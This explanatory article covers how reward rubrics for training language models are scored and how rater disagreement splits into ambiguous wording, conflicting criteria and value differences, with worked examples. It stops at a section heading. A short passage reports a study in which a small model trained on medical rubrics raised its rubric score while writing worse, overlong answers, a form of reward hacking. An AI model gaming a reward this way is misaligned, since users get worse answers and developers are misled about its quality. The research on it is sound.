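# What rater disagreement shows about a reward rubric: unclear wording, conflicting criteria or different values

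## How raters apply a rubric and how their disagreement is measured

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A program can score a sum or a piece of code by checking the result, but no program can check whether medical advice is good, so for such tasks developers increasingly write a rubric, which is a list of criteria, sometimes weighted. A rater judges each answer against the criteria, and the developer computes the reward from those judgments. The rater may be a person or another language model, which researchers usually call a judge.

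A criterion is one requirement in the rubric, and a criterion verdict is a rater's decision on that requirement. An overall verdict is the rater's decision on the whole answer, or the choice between two answers. Raters who give identical criterion verdicts can still give different overall verdicts if the rubric lets them decide how to combine the criteria. Shan and Shao (2026) point out in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a rubric is written in ordinary language and can be worded as vaguely as any other text.

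In an invented example, a worried user describes a symptom, and the answer names a rare cancer and accurately states its odds. The rubric has two criteria, "gives the possible causes in full" and "does not alarm the user needlessly", and no rule for combining them. Of five raters who apply the rubric, three call the answer acceptable and two do not.

### From verdicts to a reward

The usual way to turn verdicts into a reward is a weighted sum. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, asked a judge model for a yes or no on each criterion and computed

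r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ),

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. Models also wrote the rubrics, with 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or pitfall. The researchers set the weights for these labels by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. (They worded a pitfall as something the answer avoids, so that avoiding it earns credit.) With one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the essential one still collects 1.9 of 2.9 points, a reward of 0.66.

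Gunjal and colleagues also tried a method in which the judge sees the whole rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. This did best overall in their tests, and they describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control but sometimes brittle. A single rating makes it harder to find out later why raters disagreed, because it doesn't include a verdict on each criterion.

In their training runs the model wrote sixteen answers to each prompt, the judge scored all sixteen, and the algorithm shifted the model towards the answers that scored higher than the others. Training therefore depends on the differences between scores. Suppose a developer gives the two criteria of the cancer example equal weight. An answer that the judge finds complete but needlessly alarming gets 0.5. An answer that leaves the cancer out and reassures the user also gets 0.5, so training favours neither. If the developer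 instead gives completeness 0.6 and the other criterion 0.4, the fuller answer always scores higher. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides which criterion takes priority, which the rubric's wording left open.

The scoring formula can also change the reward, even when the criterion verdicts are the same. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, lets experts assign weights from −10 to 10, adds up the weights of all criteria that hold, and divides by the sum of the positive weights. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits each merit present and each fault avoided, then divides by the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose a rubric has one merit worth 10 and one fault worth −5. An answer with both scores 0.5 by the first formula and 0.67 by the second. An answer with neither scores 0 and 0.33,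 so the gap between the two answers is 0.5 by the first formula and 0.33 by the second.

A sum also lets an answer make up for one failure with several easy successes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) documents the effect in a small open model, Qwen3-4B, trained on medical rubrics with a weighted sum. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of criteria used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on held-out criteria written by practising clinicians. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. The researchers then grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, so that a group counted only when every criterion in it was met. This recovered about a third of the loss. Models judged all the answers in these experiments, so the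 physicians influenced the results only through the wording of the held-out criteria.

*V-Rubrics* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which one confirmed pitfall cancels all other credit. The reward formula therefore includes a priority rule, which determines which criterion prevails when criteria conflict.

Equal weights do not guarantee equal influence either. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that when a judge gives graded scores, the score gap between meeting and missing a criterion can be wider for some criteria than for others. The criteria with wider gaps then count for more. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) treat the pattern of verdicts as evidence about a single underlying quality instead of adding points. Their method assumes that a higher-quality answer is more likely to meet each criterion. The cancer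 example fits that assumption badly, since a fuller list of causes may well be more frightening.

### The design norm: atomic and objective criteria

A weighted sum works best when raters can decide each criterion separately, and the norm among people who build rubrics is that criteria should be atomic and objective. Akyürek and colleagues call a criterion atomic if it evaluates exactly one aspect of the answer, and objective if it is true or false and a majority of readers should agree on which. They also say that a criterion should contain all the information a rater needs to apply it, and that no two criteria should penalise the same mistake. They had 182 legal and financial professionals write 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks under these rules. Read literally, the majority test is very weak, because at least three of any five people will always agree in a yes-or-no vote.

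*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,147 pairs of answers with human-written rubrics, uses a stricter procedure. Each criterion must be a single yes-or-no constraint. Annotators write two to ten criteria from the user's instruction alone, without seeing the answers, so that preferring one answer cannot influence the rubric. Two annotators work independently, then a senior reviewer merges their lists, keeps the agreed criteria and removes subjective or ambiguous ones. The criteria are then checked for contradictions.

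The procedure seems to work. On 100 sampled pairs, two human annotators using these rubrics chose the reference answer 92.0% of the time, compared with 61.0% when they used rubrics written by a Gemini model. Some of this success probably comes from selection, though. If reviewers drop every criterion on which the writers differ, later raters will have less to disagree about, but the rubric will omit whatever the writers could not settle. A criterion such as "Does not alarm the user needlessly" might be dropped this way, even though responses could still alarm users needlessly.

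Even clear criteria do not always determine the overall verdict. Zhang and colleagues describe a question about hydration on which both answers met every criterion and the rubric had no tie-break. This left the judge, a model, with discretion, meaning freedom to choose when the criteria do not determine the verdict. The judge picked one answer because it "aligns more with healthy hydration practices", a consideration that was not in the rubric.

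### Where people's verdicts enter

Models give most of the verdicts during training because there are so many answers to grade. Gunjal and colleagues had about 20,000 medical prompts, so a single pass with sixteen answers per prompt would produce about 320,000 answers. People give their verdicts at other stages.

A preference label records which of two answers a rater thought was better. A separate network, the reward model, learns from many such labels to score new answers. Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which puts the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. If three of five raters choose A, the reward gap that best fits their votes is ln(3/2), about 0.41, whether the other two misread the instructions or understood them and wanted something else.

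People can also grade answers on the rubric directly. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) asked at least 736 clinicians to choose between answers without knowing which model wrote them, and to score the answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. The clinicians made 26,804 choices. The model they preferred most strongly, GPT-OSS-120B, received a failing harmlessness score in 18.0% of ratings, while Llama 3.3 70B, near the bottom by preference, received one in 6.8%. The models did not all face the same cases, so these figures can't be used to rank them. Single comparisons give better evidence that preference and safety scores can differ, because a substantial fraction of votes went to an answer that the clinician had scored no higher on safety than the other. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement between annotators,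 Xu and Jurgens (2026) also report that ratings and pairwise choices capture related but distinct judgments. They add that fine-grained scales produce more variation than yes-or-no labels, so some disagreement depends on how researchers ask for a verdict.

The remaining use of human verdicts is to check the judge model. Gunjal and colleagues tested whether judge models scored an answer that medical practitioners had approved above a deliberately altered version of it. Judge models of every size tested were more accurate when shown the rubric. Akyürek and colleagues instead compared judge and expert verdicts on each criterion, which requires a measure of agreement.

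### Measuring disagreement

For a single answer and a panel of n raters, the simplest measure is pairwise disagreement, the share of all pairs of raters whose verdicts differ:

2 × pass × fail / (n(n − 1)).

The 3 to 2 split in the cancer example gives 2 × 3 × 2 / (5 × 4) = 0.6. Five raters form ten pairs, and six of those pairs join someone who passed the answer to someone who failed it. A 4 to 1 split gives 0.4 and a unanimous panel gives 0, so the maximum for five raters is 0.6. The maximum depends on the size of the panel. Two raters who differ score 1.0, while a hundred raters split evenly score about 0.51, so comparisons between panels of different sizes are unreliable.

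Over many answers, some agreement will come about by luck. Two raters who each pass most answers will often coincide even if neither has read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 items with these results:

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 60 | 15 |
| Rater A fails | 10 | 15 |

Raters A and B agree on 75 of the 100 items, so observed agreement is 0.75. Rater A passes 75% of the items and rater B passes 70%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass an item with probability 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 and both would fail it with probability 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, so chance agreement is 0.60. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved, which here is (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

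Kappa also depends on the mix of items. If the raters still split on 25 items but both pass 70 and both fail 5, observed agreement stays at 0.75, while chance agreement rises to 0.71 and kappa drops to about 0.14. A low kappa can therefore mean that nearly all the answers were good, which leaves little room for observed agreement to exceed chance agreement. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it can handle any number of raters, missing verdicts, and graded scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones.

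Agreement between experts is moderate on real rubrics. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts grade answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks, criterion by criterion, and the experts' average kappa was 0.589. Against the same experts, the judge model o4-mini scored 0.603, GPT-4.1 scored 0.605 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.535. The researchers chose o4-mini because it agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other and cost less to run. That is a sensible standard for picking a judge, but it doesn't show why the experts disagreed. If some of their disagreement comes from badly worded criteria, a judge can meet the standard even though the criteria still need rewording.

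In a separate check, independent experts endorsed 93.9% of the criteria as accurate, relevant and well constructed. This is a raw percentage, while kappa corrects for chance, so the gap between the two figures has no exact meaning. Still, professionals can approve a criterion and then disagree about whether a given answer meets it. The researchers also pooled all grades before computing kappa, so the result cannot show whether the disagreement was spread across the whole rubric or concentrated in a few criteria.

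None of these measures records why raters disagreed, and the right fix depends on the reason. An ambiguous criterion, one that competent raters with the same facts and values can read in different ways, needs rewriting. A criterion conflict, in which two clear criteria favour different verdicts, needs a priority rule. A sharper definition of "needlessly" will not help raters who already agree on what the word means but are unsure whether completeness or calm should take priority. In a value difference, raters disagree about what is good or important, even when they share the reading and the facts. Someone then has to decide whose judgment the reward should reflect. A developer who takes the majority verdict on the cancer answer has already made that decision, perhaps without noticing, because the answer counts as acceptable and the two dissenting votes do not affect the reward. Shan and Shao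 warn that the choice of aggregation can conceal whose values dominate.

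## Ambiguous criteria: one wording, several readings

A criterion is ambiguous only if competent raters with the same facts and values read it in ways that lead to different verdicts. A rater who overlooks half the sentence has made a mistake, which doesn't make the criterion ambiguous. Different readings don't affect the reward as long as they lead to the same verdicts, so loose wording can go unnoticed until the model writes an answer on which the verdicts differ.

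### Two senses, a vague threshold, a missing policy

Some ambiguous criteria contain a word or phrase with two senses. In the cancer example, "gives the possible causes in full" could require a complete list of causes or a full explanation of each one. An answer that lists every cause in one line passes only on the first reading. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule to minimise harm, where "harm" could mean only physical harm or could include emotional and reputational harm. Rubric writers can fix this kind of ambiguity by choosing one sense and writing it down.

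A vague threshold is different, because raters agree on what the criterion means but not on how much it takes to meet it. They may all take "alarm the user needlessly" to mean frightening the user more than the medical facts warrant, and still draw the line in different places. They need a cut-off, or graded examples on either side of it, rather than a dictionary definition.

In other cases raters understand every word and agree on what the answer contains, but the rubric has a missing decision policy, meaning it has no rule for turning that into a verdict. For example, a criterion may require the answer to give cancer as a cause, without saying whether "a growth that can spread to other organs" counts if the answer never uses the word cancer. The rubric may also leave unclear which situations a criterion covers. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and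 colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a school policy that students cannot use AI for their homework, and a student who uses AI to quiz herself on the course material. The policy doesn't prohibit this, but it doesn't clearly permit it either. The same problem arises in a rubric when a criterion concerns drug doses and the answer mentions no drug. Unlike a criterion conflict, a missing decision policy involves only one criterion, so a rule about which criterion takes priority would not fix it.

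Raters can also disagree because the user's prompt or the model's answer is unclear. If the user writes "I've had this lump for ages", one rater may assume weeks and another years, so they will differ on how much alarm is needless. If the answer calls a disease "not unusual at your age", raters may differ on whether that is reassurance or a warning. Rewording the criterion fixes neither problem. A simple check is to supply the missing detail and ask the raters again with the criterion unchanged. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier workflow of this kind, Chen and Zhang's *Judgment Sieve* (2023), which separated a person's uncertainty about an item, often due to missing context, from disagreement between people with different perspectives. Adding context reduced the uncertainty, and deliberation reduced the disagreement. Using a single remedy for both tended to improve one and worsen the other.

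### Why no wording settles every case

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a rule that bans vehicles from a park to explain why some uncertainty always remains. A car is plainly a vehicle, but roller skates, bicycles and toy cars are harder to classify. Hart held that general words have a core of settled meaning and an uncertain edge, and in *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this feature of rules their open texture.

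His explanation is that rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they would want in every case. The people who banned cars for the sake of quiet may never have asked themselves whether a child's electric car is worth a little noise, so whoever applies the rule has to decide. Changing "vehicles" to "motor vehicles" would allow bicycles, but it would leave the toy car undecided and raise the question of mobility scooters. Lon Fuller, replying to Hart in 1958, argued that applying a rule depends on its purpose even in core cases. He imagined a military truck in working order, set up in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the ban was meant to cover it.

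A rubric developer could replace "does not alarm the user needlessly" with "states the odds of any cancer it names". This would settle most answers, but raters would still have to decide whether "very rare" states the odds. The problem is worse in reinforcement learning than in a fixed exam, because the model's answers change during training and may drift towards cases the developer never considered. A realistic aim is therefore to reduce disagreement on the answers the model is likely to give.

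Some loose wording may also be worth keeping. He et al. point out that legislators often choose a broad standard because it adapts to circumstances they cannot predict, but that courts use precedent and appeals to apply it consistently. Methods that train a model on written principles have no comparable safeguard.

### Cases with human graders

Careful preparation can remove much of the ambiguity before grading starts. *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a course at the Technical University of Darmstadt in which instructors graded computer science students' research proposals on 36 criteria, each with a short scale such as 0 to 2. Before the course, the instructors reviewed the criteria and made the definitions clearer. They also met to discuss difficult cases, and two of them graded each draft independently so that the researchers could measure agreement.

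Even a criterion that sounds mechanical, such as whether a student's proposal follows the template, can be read in more than one way. The template calls for a motivation, an approach in three parts, a schedule and a bibliography. Suppose a student puts the related work in the motivation. Two instructors can agree on where the text is and still disagree about whether this violates the template. A list of departures that count as violations would help, but students could still depart from the template in ways the list doesn't cover.

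*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a missing decision policy among experts grading the Thai bar exam. Three trained examiners scored the same 15 essay answers from 0 to 10, each using the question, a model answer and the official grading regulation. The regulation sorts answers by whether the conclusion is right and how good the reasoning is. A correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 with "unusable" reasoning and 7 to 8 with "good" reasoning.

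Three answers reached the right conclusion about a company's liability without citing the provision that decides the case, the exception for third parties acting in good faith in section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code. Examiner A gave these answers 1, 1 and 2, examiner B gave 7, 7 and 6, and examiner C gave 8, 7 and 6.5. All three agreed that the conclusions were correct and that the citation was missing. The regulation has no rule on whether such an omission makes the reasoning unusable or only lowers the score by a point or two within a higher band.

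These three answers account for most of the panel's disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 over all 15 answers and 0.73 without the three. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that the variance lies in the rubric and not in the raters. An obvious rival explanation is that A is simply a harsher marker, and the mean scores allow a test of it:

| Examiner | Three contested answers | Other twelve answers |
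|---|---|---|
| A | 1.33 | 5.50 |
| B | 6.67 | 6.25 |
| C | 7.17 | 6.08 |

A harsh marker should mark everything down by a similar amount. Rater A scored the three contested answers about 5.6 points below the average of B and C, but the other twelve only about 0.7 points below. A also gave two of those twelve the highest score of any rater. General harshness therefore explains very little of the split.

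A narrower version of the rival explanation is still possible, though. A may believe that a lawyer who cannot name the decisive provision has not earned the marks, whatever the regulation provides. The examiners would then disagree about what good legal work requires, but the disagreement would show up only where a decisive citation is missing. All three contested answers come from one question and have the same omission, so we cannot tell from the scores whether A holds this belief or just reads "unusable" differently. A's reaction to a new line in the regulation that put such answers in the 7 to 8 band would help to settle this. If A accepted the line as a clarification, the wording was the problem. If A thought it was the wrong standard for admitting lawyers, the examiners have different values, and the gap in the regulation only allowed them to score by those values.

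The researchers are right to change the wording, since one added sentence would probably bring the scores together. But it would do so whether the examiners had read the criterion differently or disagreed about what it should reward, because examiners can follow a rule they dislike. A drop in disagreement after rewording therefore does not by itself prove that the criterion was ambiguous.

### Entropy as a measure of ambiguity

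He and colleagues propose a way to put a number on the ambiguity of a rule. They take a set of reasonable interpreters, ask each one whether a conversation complies with the rule, and compute the Shannon entropy of the verdicts,

D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where p(y) is the share of interpreters who return verdict y. For a 3 to 2 split this is −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4), or 0.97 bits. A 4 to 1 split gives 0.72 bits, an even split gives 1 and a unanimous panel gives 0. For yes-or-no verdicts, entropy ranks splits in the same order as the pairwise disagreement of the previous section. What is new is the choice of panel. He and colleagues call an interpretation reasonable if it relies on the text of the rule, has some legal or practical justification, and is free of contradictions. If interpreters who meet this test still disagree, the researchers infer that the rule, or the set of acceptable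 ways to read it, is underspecified.

All the interpreters in their experiments were language models. One panel consisted of five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The other was a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, given twelve different instructions on how to read a rule, modelled on theories and canons that courts use to interpret statutes. One instruction was to stick to the ordinary meaning of the words, and another was to follow the rule's purpose. The 56 rules came from Anthropic's published list of principles for its model Claude, and the conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real users' chats with ChatGPT.

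In the five-model panel, 20 of the 56 rules drew at least one dissent in more than half of the conversations. A rule that answers must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination drew dissent in 94% of them. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic wrote the principles for choosing the better of two answers, and the researchers turned them into requirements on a single answer. Raters can sensibly judge which of two answers better supports equality, but it is much less clear whether an answer about spreadsheet formulas "recognizes" equality, and the reworded rule doesn't cover conversations in which the subject never comes up.

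In *Autorubric*, a study of rubric grading by language models, two model judges disagreed 27.9% of the time on criteria about critical analysis and 14.3% on criteria about depth, compared with 21.5% overall. The authors warn that these figures are descriptive. They don't show that "critical analysis" is the vaguer term, because the answers may have been closer to a tie on those criteria.

#### Telling the judges how to read

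He and colleagues tested two remedies. In one, they left the rule unchanged and gave all five models the same instruction on how to read it. They tested each of the twelve instructions on the five rules with the highest entropy in that panel, using 5,000 conversations. The table gives average entropy in bits.

| What the rule requires of an answer | No instruction | Best instruction | Worst instruction |
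|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Most instructions helped, but none was best for every rule. Telling the judge models to treat any list in a rule as exhaustive gave the best result for the equality and human-control rules and the worst for the rule on assumptions. A stricter count subtracts new disagreement in conversations where the models had all agreed before. By that count, only one of the twelve instructions helped with the rule on humanity's benefit.

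Reducing the set of permitted readings can raise entropy, although He and colleagues argue in their theoretical discussion that it never can. If four of five readings favour "yes" and an instruction rules out three of those four, entropy rises from 0.72 bits to 1. Hart made the related point that the canons judges use can reduce uncertainty but not remove it, because the canons are themselves general rules that need interpretation. The results fit Hart's point, as even the best instructions left between 0.40 and 0.57 bits of entropy.

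#### Rewriting the rule

The other remedy was to change the text. The researchers chose the five rules that most divided the panel of one model with twelve reading instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to rewrite those rules. The reward gave 80% of the weight to agreement among the twelve interpreters and 20% to closeness to the original text, measured letter by letter. They trained it on conversations that had split the interpreters almost evenly.

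The best rewrites nearly eliminated disagreement. On 5,000 conversations the rewriting model had not seen, average entropy fell from 0.27–0.41 bits to 0.02–0.10 bits, depending on the rule. For example, the model changed a rule that an answer must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty to say that it must not "promote or condone" them.

The new rule is clearer but weaker. A bread recipe satisfies it but arguably fails the old version, which required active opposition. This change probably explains much of the gain in agreement, because few ordinary conversations promote torture and almost any answer now passes. The researchers asked seven people whether the rewrites had kept the original meaning, with 1 for preserved, 0 for unsure and −1 for significantly changed. The torture rewrite averaged 0.43, so most but not all of the seven accepted it.

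In an alternative method, the rewriting model received examples of disputed conversations and an instruction to keep the rule's core intent, but no numerical penalty for drifting from the text. The model turned a rule to minimise long-term risks for humanity into a demand for at least one original, safety-promoting song or rhyme. The seven people rated the new rule −0.86 on average. Interpreters can easily agree on whether an answer contains a song, so low entropy is no evidence that a rule still requires what its author wanted. He and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend that people review the final wording.

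### Who counts as a reasonable interpreter

The entropy of a rule depends heavily on the panel. Among the five models, the equality rule was the most disputed of the 56, with an entropy of 0.81 bits. When a single model was given different reading instructions, the same rule was among the most stable, with at most 0.03 bits. The five models disagreed on the torture rule in only 24% of conversations, one of the lowest figures, but it was the third most disputed rule when one model read it in different ways. A developer choosing five rules to reword would have picked an entirely different set with each panel.

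The single-model panel fits the definition of ambiguity at the start of this section more closely, because it uses the same model throughout and varies only the reading, so any split must come from the reading. But the researchers chose the twelve instructions by hand, and some may produce readings that no actual rater would adopt. The five-model panel has more natural variety, but its models also differ in ability, training and how readily they answer yes. Any of these differences can raise entropy even when the wording is clear.

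A panel of models can also fail to reveal ambiguity that divides people. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 26 model judges the Thai exam answers and the same regulation. On the three contested answers, 22 of the models averaged 5 or more, near examiners B and C. Three fell between those examiners and A, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came near A, with scores of 0.5, 1 and 5.5. On the whole question that included these answers, alpha was 0.68 for the three models the researchers studied most closely and −0.34 for the examiners, which means the examiners agreed less than chance would predict. A developer who tested the regulation on only those three models would have seen little reason to add the missing sentence.

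The formula also doesn't distinguish ambiguity from a difference in values. Suppose five raters all take "needlessly" to mean "without medical reason" and agree on the medical facts, but split 3 to 2 because two of them think a patient's peace of mind is a medical reason to hold back a remote possibility. The entropy is 0.97 bits, the same as if they had split 3 to 2 because they read the word differently. All five also pass the test of reasonableness, which requires relevance, justification and consistency but not shared values. The entropy of a panel's verdicts can therefore be taken as a measure of ambiguity only if there is separate evidence that its members share the same values.

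### A measure that includes viewpoints by design

Dong and colleagues build on the entropy measure but ask a different question, namely how much the people affected by a policy would disagree about what it permits. Their score, called DELTA, needs a set of policies, a set of concrete cases and a set of raters. Each rater answers two questions about each case: does the policy permit it, and does the policy prohibit it? A rater who answers yes and no scores 1, a rater who answers no and yes scores 0, and a rater who gives the same answer to both scores 0.5. If x̄ is the average over the raters, the disagreement on that case is

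d = 4x̄(1 − x̄),

and DELTA is the average of d over all the cases. A 3 to 2 split among raters who have made up their minds gives 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96.

The pair of questions lets us divide d into a part from raters who are undecided and a part from disagreement between raters. Suppose two raters score 1, two score 0.5 and one scores 0. The average is again 0.6 and d is again 0.96, but 0.40 of it now comes from the two raters who could not say whether the policy applied. A large undecided part suggests that the text doesn't settle the case even for an individual reader, as one would expect when a decision policy is missing. The part from disagreement between raters is harder to interpret, because it includes both raters who confidently adopt different readings and raters who have different values.

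DELTA is meant to include both. Dong and colleagues recommend raters with a wide range of viewpoints. In the automated version, a language model invents the raters in opposed pairs, such as a university administrator and a student activist, and writes a paragraph on each one's values and concerns. Another model then gives verdicts as that person.

To test the automated version, the researchers compared it with human verdicts on 20 campus speech policies, applied to 20 cases based on real controversies. Thirty US adults judged each policy, with equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents. The rank correlation between the simulated and human scores was 0.48, which the researchers call moderate. The automated version did much better than asking a model to rate each policy's ambiguity directly. However, the test covered only campus speech, and scores from different sets of cases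 or raters cannot be compared.

Another of their tests shows that a policy's DELTA score can differ greatly from how clear its wording is. They constructed ten policies on which the simulated raters should agree and ten on which they should disagree, based on the 1999 Australian referendum on becoming a republic. DELTA scored the ten agreed policies as the least ambiguous, as intended. Models that rated the same texts directly for ambiguity produced nearly the opposite order. Dong and colleagues count this as a failure of the direct ratings, which is right if the goal is to predict disputes. But a clearly worded policy can still divide people who want different things from it, so a developer who used DELTA to choose which criteria to reword could waste effort on some that were already clear.

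## Conflicting criteria: clear requirements that favour different verdicts

A criterion conflict occurs when two clear criteria favour different verdicts on an answer and the rubric has no rule for which takes priority. Raters who agree on every criterion can then still disagree about the overall verdict. A developer reading the rubric can easily overlook the conflict, because the two criteria may favour the same verdict on thousands of answers before the model writes one that meets the first and misses the second.

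### Contradictions and trade-offs

Some conflicts are contradictions, in which no answer can meet both criteria. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. One rule requires the model to operate within applicable law, and another requires it to tell the user about any content it leaves out for legal reasons. If a local law bans certain information and also forbids acknowledging the omission, the model must break either the first rule by mentioning the omission or the second by staying silent.

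Other conflicts are trade-offs, where some answers would meet both criteria but the one being rated meets only one. The cancer example is a trade-off because a more careful answer could have named the same cancer and calmly explained why the user probably doesn't have it.

The difference affects what training can achieve. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum, the model writes three answers to the worried user, and the developer tries two sets of weights:

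| Answer | Completeness 0.6, calm 0.4 | Completeness 0.4, calm 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A: complete but alarming | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B: calm but omits the cancer | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C: complete and calm | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Answer B scores higher than answer A when the weight on completeness is below 0.5, so a change from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses the preference between them even though every criterion verdict stays the same. Answer C scores highest under either set of weights. In a trade-off, the weights matter most until the model finds an answer like C. In a contradiction, no such answer exists, so the weights always determine which criterion the model learns to sacrifice.

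With graded scores, the weight at which the verdict changes also depends on the answers. If A scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.4 for calm, and B scores 0.6 and 0.8, then A leads by 0.3 on completeness and trails by 0.4 on calm. A wins only if completeness gets more than 4/7 (about 57%) of the total weight. Equal weights favour B here, even though they may look neutral.

Developers may also change the weights for reasons unrelated to priorities. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lowers the weights of criteria that tend to go together, so that the reward doesn't count the same merit several times. If a rubric had three overlapping criteria on completeness and one on calm, this correction would shift the balance towards calm, although nobody had decided that calm matters more. With the corrected weights, GPT-4o as judge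 picked the better answer in 73.3% of 350 pairs, up from 70.0% with equal weights, a difference of about a dozen pairs. Those pairs cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, where there is usually a correct answer to check the weights against, but no answer key can settle whether completeness should matter more than calm.

### How often principles leave the choice to the annotator

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a list of principles fails to determine which of two answers is better. It calls the annotator's freedom in such cases "discretion", a term from legal theory.

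Their scheme starts with two answers to the same prompt. For each principle, a rater decides which answer follows it better, or that neither does. There are then three possibilities:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours one of the answers, and none favours the other.
- Conflict: each answer has at least one principle in its favour.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer.

In one illustration from Buyl and colleagues, "Take an aspirin" is the more helpful answer, but "See a doctor" is better at referring the user to an expert. The two principles conflict, so the annotator has to choose which one prevails. When no principle favours either answer, the annotator has to choose for reasons outside the list of principles. When there is a consensus among the principles, the annotator has no discretion. Buyl and colleagues define discretion arbitrariness as the rate at which annotators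 nevertheless choose the answer that the consensus disfavours, excluding pairs on which the annotator has no preference.

The scheme doesn't separate contradictions from trade-offs because it covers only two answers at a time. A third answer might have been helpful and also referred the user to a doctor.

#### The audit

Buyl and colleagues applied the scheme to two public datasets in which people had chosen between answers. These were the harmlessness part of Anthropic's hh-rlhf, with 2,354 test pairs, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which also has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Neither dataset comes with a full list of principles, so they borrowed 21 from an earlier project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, including "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible" and "The AI should not say racist or sexist things".

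| | hh-rlhf | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 50.7% | 39.1% |
| Conflict | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Indifference | 33.0% | 47.4% |
| Discretion arbitrariness of the human choices | 28.9% | 14.4% |

The principles did not determine the better answer in about half of the hh-rlhf pairs and three fifths of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. In most of these pairs, the principles favoured neither answer, so a rule for which principle takes priority would have helped with only a minority of them. In hh-rlhf, people also chose the opposite answer on about 345 pairs where the principles agreed, nearly as many as the roughly 380 pairs where the principles conflicted.

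In one of the hh-rlhf conflicts, a user with no work experience wants to invent some to get a job as a lawyer. In the first answer, the assistant asks whether the résumé is bad because the user hasn't done the things claimed on it. In the second, it offers to help fix the résumé. The principles on serving the common good and not giving professional advice favoured the first answer, while those on being helpful and non-threatening favoured the second. The annotator chose the first. A reward model trained on that label gets the annotator's choice, but no information about which of the four principles mattered.

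Buyl and colleagues try to recover this information by taking the pairs of answers on which any two principles conflict and counting how often the human choice agrees with each principle. They then give each principle a single priority score, much as chess ratings summarise wins and losses. In hh-rlhf, the resulting ranking, in effect an unwritten priority rule, put rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty near the top, and being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech near the bottom.

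The counts pool the choices of many annotators, though. If annotators favour one principle over another in 60% of conflicts, each annotator may be weighing the two case by case and favouring the first 60% of the time, or the annotators may have different values, with 60% always favouring the first and the rest never doing so.

The unwritten ranking also doesn't pass reliably into trained models. The researchers trained two reward models on the hh-rlhf choices, and these ordered about 14% and 21% of pairs of principles differently from the human choices. They then used the reward models to train two language models. Neither moved closer to the human ranking, as the share of pairs ordered differently went from 69% to 71% in one and from 39% to 44% in the other. However, the researchers tested the language models on choosing between answers, whereas training had rewarded them for writing answers.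 A model may well learn to write in line with a ranking without applying it when it judges answers.

#### What GPT-4o's verdicts do to the result

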